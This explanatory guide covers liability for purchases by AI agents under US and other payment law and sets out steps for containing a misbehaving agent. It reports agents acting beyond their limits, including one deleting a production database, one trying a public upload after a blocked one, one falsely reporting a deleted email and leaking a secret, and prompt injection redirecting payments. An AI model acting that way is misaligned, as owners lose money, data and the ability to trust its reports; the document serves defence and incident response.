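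The rule makes an exception for anyone the customer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account. That person's transfers count as unauthorized only if the customer has told the bank that "transfers by that person are no longer authorized". The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers until the customer gives the bank that notice.

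Suppose someone lends their brother a debit card to buy the $131 running shoes. On Monday the brother also buys himself a $900 bicycle. The cardholder calls the bank on Tuesday morning, and that afternoon the brother buys a $400 watch. The cardholder has to pay for the bicycle, even if the charge is still pending when they call, but should get the $400 back.

Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover a small company's account. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Tang, 2026), written for the law firm Goodwin, explains that state law governs business payment orders and all wire transfers. If a bank and its business customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorized it. A company therefore has even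 more reason to cut off a misbehaving agent's access before arguing about refunds.

### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and software is neither. A court could still treat the agent like the brother who borrowed the card. Tang considers it largely settled that anyone who shares a login with another person or an AI agent bears the cost of the payments they make until the bank learns that the access has ended, unless the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. A court could also reach that result without calling software a person, because the company that runs the agent is an organization and the owner has arguably given that company access. This argument is weaker for an agent such as OpenClaw, which runs on the owner's computer.

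A court could instead treat the agent as the owner's tool. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did this with Perplexity's shopping assistant on 4 August 2026, in a case Amazon brought under a computer fraud law. The court found that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) quotes the court calling the assistant a tool, "however advanced".

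The court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order against Perplexity in place, and its ruling doesn't interpret Regulation E. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity's position on access, notes that the court said there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. But the fraud law's wording raised a similar question about who counts as the person acting, so banks and customers may both cite the ruling.

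The tool reading probably doesn't help the owner. The basic definition of an unauthorized transfer requires that a person other than the customer started it. If the agent is only a tool, the customer probably started the transfer, so it was never unauthorized, even though the exception for people who were given access shouldn't apply to a tool. To recover the cost of a mistaken purchase this way, the owner would need the court to count the agent as a person in the definition but not in the exception, which seems unlikely. The owner therefore probably pays for an agent's honest mistakes before notice under both readings.

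The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, however, leaves open whether a customer who authorizes an agent has "provided" an access device. The question matters for an agent that never sees the password because a password manager fills it in, or that pays with a card already saved at a shop. The association also points out that the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized.

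Lande (2026), a bank lawyer, warns banks in *New Reg E Liability* that they could end up paying for agents' errors. Lande gives the example of an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether the customer could claim that someone fraudulently induced them to trust it with the card. That claim would be strong if the agent were a fake built to steal card numbers, but much weaker if a real product made a mistake, because a mistake isn't fraud.

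The owner also has to show that they received no benefit from the purchase, and a claim can fail on this point alone. If the agent buys the wrong running shoes and the owner wears them, the owner will struggle to argue that they received no benefit. The owner should leave unwanted goods unopened and arrange to return them.

Whether the agent or its company counts as a person, or the agent is only the owner's tool, matters more after the owner has notified the bank. If either counts as a person, the notice ends its authority, and the bank should bear the cost of later transfers that don't benefit the owner. If the agent is a tool, there may be no other person whose authority the notice can end. The owner should therefore name both the agent and the company behind it, and also ask the bank to block the card to prevent further disputed purchases.

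### Credit cards

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized use, and only for use before the card issuer is notified. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

An owner who tells an agent to buy trail shoes gives it actual authority. Implied authority covers what the task reasonably requires, such as paying for shipping. Apparent authority depends on what the owner's conduct leads others to believe. A shop that sees the owner's login, saved card and home address may reasonably believe the agent is allowed to buy, even if the owner set a limit the shop couldn't see.

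Tang thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether authorizing an AI agent gives it this kind of authority. As with debit cards, the issuer must prove that the use was authorized.

Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, regardless of who was authorized to make the purchase. If the agent ordered size 9 and the shop sent size 7, the shop made the mistake, and the agent's role hardly matters. If the agent ordered road shoes instead of trail shoes and the shop sent exactly those, the owner can't easily say that the shop broke the agreement. The owner would have to refuse the delivery or send it back, and then argue that they never accepted the shoes.

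Tang expects some customers to use this right for ordinary buyer's remorse, and notes that the shop usually bears the loss when a dispute succeeds. Shops therefore have a reason to contest weak claims. An owner with a genuine complaint should save the agent's instructions, the order confirmation and any messages about the return.

The card networks offer broader protection than the law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the networks' "zero liability" rules cover unauthorized transactions, subject to conditions. The card issuer refunds the customer and can then pass the loss to the shop through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the purchase was properly authorized. These rules don't settle whether a purchase an agent makes by mistake counts as unauthorized.

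Better records could help settle who pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, creates a signed record of what the user told the agent to buy and another of the actual cart. Tang reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to verify the user's instructions and keep transaction records. If the record shows a $150 limit and the agent spent $400, the owner has good evidence against the company behind the agent. But a record showing that the owner approved "running shoes, any brand" would help the shop.

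A credit card is usually safer than a debit card for purchases an agent makes. The owner may still lose an argument over whether the agent had authority to buy something, but the right to dispute the goods gives them a second way to recover the money.

### An agent's mistake or a stranger's theft

An owner has a much stronger claim if a stranger used the account. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a fraudster who hacks a company to get account details that a customer willingly shared with it. Payments the fraudster makes with those details are still unauthorized. The same is true if a fraudster hacks into the customer's phone and pays from a mobile wallet. If a thief copies a card number from an agent's transcript, payments the thief makes with it are probably unauthorized too.

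Prompt injection is harder to classify because the agent itself makes the payment. The bank could argue that the owner gave the agent access and should bear the loss. The owner could reply that the attacker used the agent much as the fraudster used the hacked phone. Treating the agent as only a tool hurts an owner whose agent made a mistake, but it would help here because the attacker would be the person who started the payment.

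| What happened | Debit card or personal bank account | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong thing before the owner told the bank | The owner probably pays | The owner probably pays, but may be able to dispute goods they didn't accept |
| The agent bought something after the owner told the bank | The bank should pay if the agent or its company counts as a person and the owner got no benefit | The owner has a stronger claim, though apparent authority could still be disputed |
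| A thief used a stolen card or password | The owner pays up to $50 after prompt notice, and more after a late one | The owner pays up to $50 |
| Hidden text made the agent pay an attacker | Unsettled; the owner can argue that the attacker started the payment | Unsettled, for a similar reason |

The owner may not know on the first day whether the purchases were a mistake or a theft. They can tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorized and that they don't yet know whether a stranger was involved. Reporting a mistake as a theft is dishonest, and the agent's transcript may disprove it. The owner could also have to pay for purchases that the bank should refund if they report a theft as a mistake.

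### Agents in bank accounts in October 2026

In October 2026, large US banks reported finding agents inside customers' accounts. Most had got in because customers gave them a username and password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which draws on reporting by Axios. A few seemed to do things their owners had not approved. One called a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder.

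David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that agents using logins their owners had shared "are in no way cyberattacks", even if they broke a bank's terms. He suggested that banks could let agents view accounts but not move money. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that the bank would not let in "just any outside agents". Morgan Stanley told CBS that it had seen no unauthorized agent activity on its platforms.

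A senior bank official told Axios, according to Mother Jones, that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, or an agent the customer authorized from one that has gone rogue. If the agent signs in with the owner's password, the bank may be unable to block it without also locking out the owner. Telling the bank that the agent is no longer authorized may therefore not stop the agent's payments, so the owner should also ask for a new login and card number.

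Some agents connect to a bank through another company. Meta's Muse, for example, can use Plaid, a service that shares financial data between banks and apps. Users may give Plaid their bank login or approve its access on the bank's website. As with other connected apps, a new password might not end this access, so the owner should also disconnect the bank in the agent's app and ask the bank to remove connected services.

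Several banks are restricting outside agents. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that they are also preparing to shut down and restore customer accounts quickly if an agent goes wrong. That could help an owner who needs an urgent block, but a bank may also lock the account before the owner calls.

### Terms that put the risk on the customer

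Banks are rewriting their terms of service to restrict agents, according to The New Republic's *AI Bots Are Accessing People’s Bank Accounts Unprompted*. The trading company Robinhood offers accounts for agents with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch, but puts the risk on the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Link's terms make the owner responsible for approving an agent's purchase requests when approval is required.

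For bank accounts and debit cards, the CFPB states that an agreement with such terms can't waive a customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. A bank also can't make a customer pay more for being careless, such as by writing a PIN on a debit card. So if a thief steals a password the owner gave an agent, the bank can't refuse a refund just because sharing the password broke its terms.

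Terms matter less for an agent's ordinary mistakes, because the owner probably has to pay for those under Regulation E anyway. They could matter more in a dispute with the company that provides the agent. Tang thinks the real legal uncertainty is in those disputes, because the outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In one of Tang's examples, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, even though nobody wrote that down.

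Suing an agent's provider over one flight the agent shouldn't have booked is rarely worthwhile. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association meeting doubted that many customers would bring small claims against agent providers, because legal costs are high and online terms often require arbitration and bar group lawsuits. Complaining to the provider is more practical, especially if its records show that the agent exceeded a clear limit.

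State of AI, a research site, mentions an American Express programme called Agent Purchase Protection, which may offer more protection. Cardholders should ask American Express which agents, purchases and errors the programme covers before relying on it for a refund.

Payments outside the card networks could leave the owner with less protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose cheaper systems, including ones based on cryptocurrency. It says these may not offer chargebacks, and it is unclear whether Regulation E applies to them. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income customers, has asked Congress to monitor how consumer protection law applies to AI agents and make sure customers stay protected.

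### Britain and the European Union

British and EU payment laws also leave it unclear who pays for an agent's purchases. *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025), an opinion column in Payment Expert, argues that Britain's refund scheme for scam victims and PSD2, the EU's main payments law, both assume that a human decides to pay. That assumption causes the same problem as the word "person" in the American rule.

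Britain's finance ministry has opened a consultation on payments by AI agents, according to Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes. The EU's AI Act does not list shopping agents as a high-risk use. The American caps and time limits below don't cover owners in Britain or the EU, who should report the incident to their bank at once and ask which deadline applies.

### What to tell the bank

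The owner should call first, because a bank can often block an account during the call, and then send the same information in writing. The phone number should come from the card or the bank's own app, since an agent following an attacker's instructions could have planted a false one in an email. A short statement is enough:

> I gave [agent], provided by [company], access to my account and the card ending in [digits]. As of [time and date], neither the agent nor the company is authorized to make payments or transfers. Please block the card, replace my login and remove any connected services.

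The owner should then list the payments they don't recognise or didn't want, with dates and amounts, and say which ones the agent made and which may involve a stranger. It helps to write down the time of the call, the employee's name and any reference number. If the bank later disputes when it received notice, these details could decide who pays for a purchase made the same day.

Under Regulation E, a customer can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts from when it is mailed (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). Benton, a specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds that someone else can notify the bank for the customer, though the bank may ask for proof that they are allowed to. A relative could therefore call for an owner who is on a plane, but another AI agent would be a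 poor choice when the bank is already worried about agents.

Under Regulation E, a bank also has "constructive notice" once it has reason to believe that someone has made or may make an unauthorized transfer. A bank that has spotted a strange agent in the account might meet that test. But the exception for people who were given access applies until the *customer* notifies the bank, so an owner shouldn't count on the bank's own discovery to end the agent's authority.

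For a credit card, the safest course is to follow the call with a written dispute, sent to the billing-error address on the statement. The owner should say whether they are disputing the agent's authority to make the purchase, the goods themselves, or both, because the bank may assess these claims differently.

### Deadlines

| When the owner acts | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| As soon as the agent misbehaves | For a debit card or bank account, the owner may have to pay for everything the agent buys before the notice |
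| Within two business days of learning that a debit card or other access device was lost or stolen | The owner's liability is at most $50 |
| Within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer | The owner's liability for a lost or stolen access device is at most $500, and the owner avoids unlimited liability for later transfers |
| Within 60 days of the credit card statement date | The owner can still dispute the charge |

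The credit card deadline comes from American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*. The limits in the middle rows apply only to payments that count as unauthorized, so reporting an agent's mistake within two days doesn't by itself cap the cost at $50.

Benton shows how much a short delay can cost. A thief steals a debit card on Monday, and its owner finds out the same day. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the owner calls on Friday. The bank can make the owner pay $500. If the owner had called on Wednesday, the bank would have blocked the second purchase and the owner would have lost at most $50.

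The two-day period excludes the day the owner learns of the theft and the bank's non-business days. The bank must allow more time if something like a hospital stay or a long trip delayed the report. If a thief took money without using a card, code or other access device, the owner owes nothing for transfers up to the end of the 60 days.

The bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error in a bank account, which it can extend to 45 days under certain conditions, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). The CFPB says the bank must start investigating promptly after an oral or written report and can't wait for the customer to send more documents. The bank also can't require the customer to contact the shop first, even if a card network's rules allow that. Once the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

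The National Consumer Law Center reports that some customers have had their accounts frozen or closed, sometimes without an explanation, after they disputed a payment as fraud. Before calling the bank, an owner with rent due that week should make sure they have another way to pay it, if this takes only a minute and the agent has stopped spending. Otherwise, they should call first.

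## How much each step saves, and which to take first

A misbehaving agent does its damage through particular paths, such as a payment card, a mailbox or a key that can delete files. If the damage through one path is steady, a single multiplication gives the loss:

> loss = damage per minute × minutes until the path closes

A limit set beforehand, such as a spending limit on the card, caps the loss. If the agent is causing losses in several ways at once, the owner adds them up.

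The time until a path closes is the sum of three delays: how long the owner takes to notice, how long they take to act, and how long the step takes to work. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, proposes "Time-to-Contain" as a measure for comparing how well agent systems withstand attacks, but a single total doesn't show which delay is longest. When the owner freezes a card, the longest delay is usually noticing the problem, but when they delete a Google API key, it may be waiting for the deletion to take effect.

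The rate should count only damage that the owner can't undo. An agent that sends one bad email a minute to customers does more lasting harm than one that moves 100 emails a minute to the trash. Deleted mail usually stays in the trash for about 30 days, according to AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for incidents with AI agents. The playbook ranks harm to people first, then permanent loss of data, then money, then reputation. Most owners could use that ranking unchanged, though a freelancer might worry more about a message to their biggest client than about losing $200.

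### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent spends $20 a minute on a card with a $500 limit. The owner notices at minute 10, presses stop at minute 11 and freezes the card at minute 13.

If the stop works, the agent has spent 11 × $20 = $220. If it fails and the owner does nothing else, the agent reaches the $500 limit at minute 25. Suppose the stop has a 20% chance of failing. The average loss over many such incidents is then:

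> stop only: 0.8 × $220 + 0.2 × $500 = $176 + $100 = $276

If the owner also freezes the card, a failed stop costs 13 × $20 = $260 instead of $500:

> stop, then freeze: 0.8 × $220 + 0.2 × $260 = $176 + $52 = $228

The freeze takes two minutes and saves $48 on average. It also cuts the worst-case loss from $500 to $260, which matters more than the average saving to someone who will go through this only once.

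Without a limit, a failed stop costs whatever the agent spends before the owner looks again.

| Situation | Stop only: average loss | Stop only: worst case | Stop, then freeze: average loss | Stop, then freeze: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 limit | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $500 limit | $276 | $500 | $228 | $260 |
| No limit; owner looks again at the one-hour mark | $416 | $1,200 | $228 | $260 |
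| No limit; owner looks again after eight hours | $2,096 | $9,600 | $228 | $260 |

If the card has a $100 limit, the agent reaches it by minute 5, before the owner knows anything is wrong, so neither stopping the agent nor freezing the card saves any money on that card. If the card has no limit, an owner who presses stop and goes to bed without freezing the card risks losing $9,600, and freezing it saves nearly $1,900 on average.

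The delay in noticing is the largest item in every row except the last two. Of the $220 lost when the stop works, the agent spends $200 before the owner notices. Damage does compound between detection and containment, as Arthur's *Incident Response and Forensics for AI Agent Security Events* (2026) warns, because an agent keeps acting while people work out what is wrong, but that window accounts for only $20 here. If a purchase alert reached the owner's phone at minute 2 and they reacted just as quickly, the average loss with both steps would fall from $228 to $68. Turning on card alerts probably saves more than any reordering of the steps.

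### Why a second step is worth taking

A stop can look successful when it isn't, because a helper agent is still running or the computer has restarted the program. If half of all failed stops look fine on the screen, then out of 100 incidents, 80 stops work and 10 fail unnoticed. An owner who sees "stopped" therefore still has a one in nine chance that the agent is spending. Freezing the card at minute 13 would prevent up to $240 of further purchases, so after an apparently successful stop the freeze is worth about $27 on average, and far more if the card has no limit.

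The freeze might fail too, perhaps because the agent is paying with a different card saved at the shop. If it fails 10% of the time, independently of whether the stop fails, both steps fail in 2% of incidents. The average loss is then about $233, and the chance of losing the full $500 drops from 20% to 2%.

This calculation depends on the two steps failing for different reasons. Pressing stop relies on the agent's software, while freezing a card relies on the bank or card company, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. Sending the agent a second message or asking it to log itself out helps much less, because whatever made it ignore the first message will probably make it ignore the next. If the second step fails whenever the first does, the average loss returns to $276.

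The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise organisations to use several overlapping controls and not rely on any single one.

### Limits and approvals when damage takes seconds

Some damage is over before a person can react. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds to cause what the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes as a 30-hour outage. When damage takes seconds and noticing it takes minutes, only safeguards already in place can reduce that loss, because the owner's containment steps come too late.

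*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar argument about far larger disasters, in which AI systems escape everyone's control. Some of these could unfold faster than people can make decisions, so the paper recommends circuit breakers for accidental failures. These are automatic cut-offs that are set up in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. A card limit works in a similar way on a household scale.

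A card for an agent should have both a cap on each purchase, to protect against one huge mistake, and a cap on total spending, to protect against a loop. Stripe's example for developers limits a card to $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. An agent that spends $20 a minute on small orders would never hit the purchase cap and would take 50 minutes to hit the monthly one. Privacy's guide *How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power* (2026) also describes cards that lock to the first merchant they're used at. That would confine the agent's spending to one shop, which makes returns simpler.

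The limit also has to be enforced outside the agent. Fireblocks, whose software lets agents pay in cryptocurrency, tells developers that its payment agent has no spending cap in its own code, and that limits apply when the agent asks Fireblocks to sign a payment. Writing "spend no more than $200" in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows them. Each limit also applies only to the card or account it is set on, so an agent with three cards limited to $500 each can spend $1,500, and the card limits don't protect the mailbox.

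Approval prompts stop a bad action before it does damage only if the person refuses it, and people approve too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

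Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with that check, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would do them no harm, so they might have been more careful with their own files. But real users of the product also approve 97% of these requests. Although most are surely harmless, it is hard to read dozens a day with full attention.

In the model, if people refuse 13.6% of approval requests, the average loss from a bad $1,000 purchase falls to $864. A $200 card limit reduces the loss to zero because the issuer declines the purchase. Spending limits are therefore the better way to cap losses wherever a service offers them.

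Requiring approval still makes sense for actions that no spending limit covers, provided the requests are few. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people read what they are approving when the decision seems to matter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval for actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting important records, and says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. An owner could reasonably require approval for payments, deletions and messages to strangers, and let the agent browse freely.

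A request for approval should also expire if nobody answers. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for supervising agents in companies and gives the example of a bank transfer that a manager has to approve within 60 seconds. If the time runs out, the software can treat the transfer as a violation and escalate it. The system is designed to risk missing an occasional violation rather than halt legitimate work by mistake. A bank might want that balance, but someone whose agent shops for running shoes can tolerate a few wrongly blocked orders.

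Owners of Anthropic's agents may now see fewer requests than they expect. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An agent may therefore be working even when its owner receives no requests.

### Stop the agent first, or revoke its access first?

Published guides disagree about what to do first, and some start with the agent itself. Lilly Tech Systems' *Incident Response & Recovery* tells people to kill the process immediately and then revoke its credentials, in case the session is still active. SafeClaw's *AI Agent Incident Response* recommends the same sequence and adds that nobody should ask the agent to stop. If the owner can't tell which program is the agent, SafeClaw suggests killing every program that runs on Node, a common platform for such software. This could also stop unrelated programs.

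This order is attractive because stopping the agent closes every path at once, including any the owner has forgotten. Solomon Neas' *Agent Incident Runbook*, written for an agent on a single machine, also begins by freezing whatever could do more harm. Neas warns against reading logs while the automation is still running, and against leaving the old token in a settings file after rotating it.

The other group begins with the accounts. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's access at each service, then disconnecting the network if necessary, then suspending the process, and killing it only as a last resort. The security company Akto lists credentials and tool permissions first, then sessions, then the agent. Reco points out that many business agents have no machine to unplug, so cutting off their access is the nearest equivalent.

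There are two arguments for this order. Revoking access at a service works whether or not the agent's software cooperates, and the OpenClaw inbox case shows why that matters. It also leaves the agent's memory intact, which may be the only record of why it acted as it did. According to a course page from Portland State University's *Incident Response*, the most common mistake in the field is destroying evidence to stop the damage, for example by powering off a computer, which wipes its working memory.

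Preserving evidence is a good reason not to kill the agent, but hardly a reason not to pause it, because pausing keeps the memory. AI Investigations itself recommends suspending the process rather than killing it. Much of the disagreement comes from guides that use "stop" to mean "kill". The NHI Management Group, which trains companies to manage the identities of software, avoids the problem by advising them to pause the agent first, then disable its identity and revoke its tokens.

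The remaining worry is that the pause will fail. But revoking access first is also risky, because an agent that loses access while it is still running may look for another way in. The revoke-first guides underrate this danger. VPNCentral reports that the PocketOS agent did this after a credential error. Anthropic describes a milder case from its own offices. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check blocked it. An owner who revokes an agent's access one account at a time gives it a series of such obstacles.

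Security teams knew of a similar problem long before AI agents. The 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes malicious software that regularly contacts another machine and starts overwriting the disk if the contact fails, so disconnecting the computer would trigger the damage. An AI agent is unlikely to react this way, but it may well try something else.

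Official guidance doesn't settle the order of these steps. NIST's 2012 guide lists criteria for choosing a strategy, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the time a step takes and how completely it works. NIST has since replaced it with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues). The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) describes this change as a move from procedures to outcomes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to have kill switches that halt an agent quickly, and warns about access that remains afterwards. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says only that containment should be reversible and prioritise stopping ongoing harm.

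None of this advice has been tested much. AI Investigations says nobody has yet tried its playbook in a real incident, and Akto, Reco and SafeClaw sell security products. The loss model at least lets us compare the two orders.

### One person with a phone

Suppose the same invented agent has a second way to spend money. It still spends $20 a minute on the virtual card, plus $10 a minute through a shop account where the owner's main card is saved. The owner notices at minute 10 and responds from the phone. Pressing stop takes one minute and works 80% of the time. Freezing the virtual card takes two minutes and ending the shop session takes three, and both always work.

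If the owner stops the agent, then freezes the card, then ends the session, the loss is $330 when the stop works and $420 when it fails, or $348 on average. If the owner freezes the card and ends the session before trying to stop the agent, the loss is $390. Stopping the agent first loses less on average, even though the example favours the other order by assuming that freezing the card and ending the session never fail and that the agent never looks for a way around them.

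Stopping the agent first is better unless the stop fails more than two times in three. If the virtual card is the only path the agent is using, the break-even failure rate is one in two. The advantage of stopping first grows with the number of paths the agent is using.

The owner can apply the same reasoning without working out the totals by giving each step a score. The score is the damage per minute the step would end, multiplied by its chance of working and divided by the minutes it takes. Stopping the agent scores 0.8 × $30 ÷ 1 = 24, freezing the card scores 10, and ending the session scores about 3. The step with the highest score goes first. In a real incident the scores will be guesses, but they often differ by enough that a rough guess will do.

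The score for stopping the agent drops sharply if the owner can't do it from the phone. Suppose the agent runs on a computer at home, half an hour away, and doesn't respond to messages. If the owner goes home to stop it, they arrive at minute 40, after it has spent the card's full $500 and another $400 at the shop. Freezing the card and ending the session from the phone would have limited the loss to $390. In this situation, the guides that recommend revoking access first are clearly right.

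Saving evidence first is expensive when the agent is spending money. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, which suits a company with security staff and an incident that isn't getting worse. Five minutes of copying would cost this owner $150. AI Investigations suggests watching the agent for 60 seconds, if that is safe, because what it does is evidence. That would cost $30. A screenshot takes a few seconds and is probably the best value of the three.

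### Two people working in parallel

With two people, the order of the steps mostly stops mattering. One person stops the agent at minute 11 and ends the shop session at minute 14, while the other freezes the card at minute 12. The average loss is $340, and the worst case falls from $420 to $380.

Those savings are small because the agent had already spent $300 when the two of them started. A second person helps more when there are many accounts to close or when one step is a long phone call to the bank.

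The second person needs their own access to the card issuer's app, which couples and small firms often haven't arranged. Arthur recommends naming an owner for every agent and writing down the roles in advance. The two people should also agree not to start investigating until both have finished. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a standard format for incident playbooks with the same rule, requiring every parallel step to be complete before the work moves on.

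### A sequence for the first minutes

Reversible steps should come before irreversible ones. In the model, once a freeze has cut the damage on a card to $0 a minute, waiting an hour to cancel the card adds no damage, and in that hour the owner may find out that the alarm was false. Killing a paused agent can wait for the same reason.

For most incidents, this order is reasonable:

1. **Pause the agent** with the stop button or stop command, and note the time. Don't wait to see whether it worked.
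2. **Freeze the card**, or disconnect the agent from the payment wallet. If the agent is deleting files or sending messages instead of spending, end its access to that account first.
3. **Lock the credential vault.** An owner who is already at the computer can do this before the freeze.
4. **End the agent's sessions and remove its connected apps**, starting with email. The owner can sign in again and reconnect them later.
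5. **Call the bank** if the agent has spent or moved any money. With two people, one can call while the other does the rest.
6. **Save the transcript and take screenshots.**
7. **Kill the process, rotate passwords and cancel cards**, where these are still necessary.

Some situations call for a different order:

- *Someone could get hurt.* If the agent controls medical equipment, a vehicle or anything similar, the owner should make people safe first, which may mean taking over by hand before switching anything off.
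- *The pause fails, or would take too long.* Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* advises destructive measures only when letting the agent continue would cost more than the lost evidence. For a home user whose agent is emptying a bank account, that is nearly always the case, so the owner should kill it.
- *A stranger may have a password or key.* The owner should rotate that credential as soon as the agent can no longer read the new one, and leave the others for later.
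- *The freeze leaks.* If the issuer still lets the agent's charges through, as American Express may with saved cards, the owner should cancel the card or end the shop session at once.
- *The agent can delete a company's live data.* Revoking that key comes before everything except pressing stop, and with two people it should happen at the same moment. Nobody should hold back because the revocation is permanent, since issuing a new key is much easier than rebuilding a database.

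## Checking that the agent is contained, and restarting it

A containment step has worked when the service it applies to refuses the agent's requests. An operator can't confirm this from the agent's own report. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the mail provider's website and found the email still there.

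Once all the containment steps are done, the owner should check at the website, the bank or the vault that the agent is contained, using a device the agent can't control.

### Testing each step

| Step | How to test it | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | Watch its log and the computer's list of running programs | A new action, or a helper program still at work |
| Locking the vault | Open the vault on the agent's computer | It opens without asking for a password or fingerprint |
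| Ending a session | Reload an account page in the agent's browser, then read the account's device list | The page still shows the account, or the agent's device is still listed |
| Changing a password | Try the old one in a private window | The old password works |
| Revoking a key | Use the old key for a harmless request, such as listing files | The service accepts any request |
| Freezing the card | Read the card's record, including declined attempts | An approval later than the freeze |

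The owner should test a key repeatedly for about half an hour, even if the first request is refused, because a deleted Google key can work on and off for a while.

A quiet log also doesn't prove that the agent is contained. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, so five minutes is too short a check. A background command may not write to the agent's log at all. The owner should watch the log for at least an hour and compare it with the sent mail and the shop's order history.

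A declined charge after the freeze shows that the card is blocked and that something is still trying to use it. The source could be the agent, a helper it started, a subscription renewal, or a thief with the card number. The shop, amount and time usually help identify which. A $131 attempt at the shoe shop seconds after the freeze is probably the agent's interrupted checkout. If the same charge is attempted every ten minutes but the agent's log shows no activity, another program or person has the card number. The owner should then look for a second running copy, end the shop session and cancel the card.

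Not every banking app shows declined attempts, but the bank can read them out over the phone. If there are none, the owner still doesn't know whether the freeze works. The owner can test it for one kind of purchase by using a safe device to try to buy something for a dollar or two. Some issuers treat saved cards differently, so the owner should also remove the card from their account at any shop the agent used.

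### What an agent can leave behind

Stopping the agent doesn't remove what it has already set up. AI Investigations recommends listing every account, credential and permission the agent had, then checking the list against each service's settings, because people routinely underestimate what they granted. The owner can then look for these things in each account:

| What the agent may have left | Where to look |
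|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | The agent's schedule page, the computer's own scheduler, and emails waiting to be sent |
| Mail forwarding rules | Forwarding, filters and shared access in the mail settings |
| New keys or connected apps | Each account's security page, and the console of each cloud service |
| Changed recovery details | Recovery email, phone number, passkeys and second factors |
| New accounts | A mailbox search for "welcome" and "verify your email", including the trash |
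| Subscriptions and free trials | Receipts, app stores and the card's record |
| Posts and sent messages | Sent mail, chat apps, social media profiles and code-hosting sites |
| Changed instructions | The agent's memory and settings files |

Mail filters deserve an early look, because a filter that deletes security alerts would hide signs of the other changes.

Checking the list of scheduled jobs in the agent's software may not be enough. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tested agents run from the command line, found that scheduled jobs survived suspending and resuming a session, and that the commands for listing and stopping work were unreliable. One job stayed on the schedule but didn't run when the agent was working without a screen. A job that has missed its time may therefore still be waiting to run, and the owner should take a screenshot, then delete the job from the schedule itself.

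An agent's posts can be hard to trace. The day after the email incident, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revealing that the secret existed. It created and removed several versions of the post, so anyone who checked only the final page would have missed the others. An agent's owner should save a copy of each post before taking it down, and contact people who received a harmful or misleading message.

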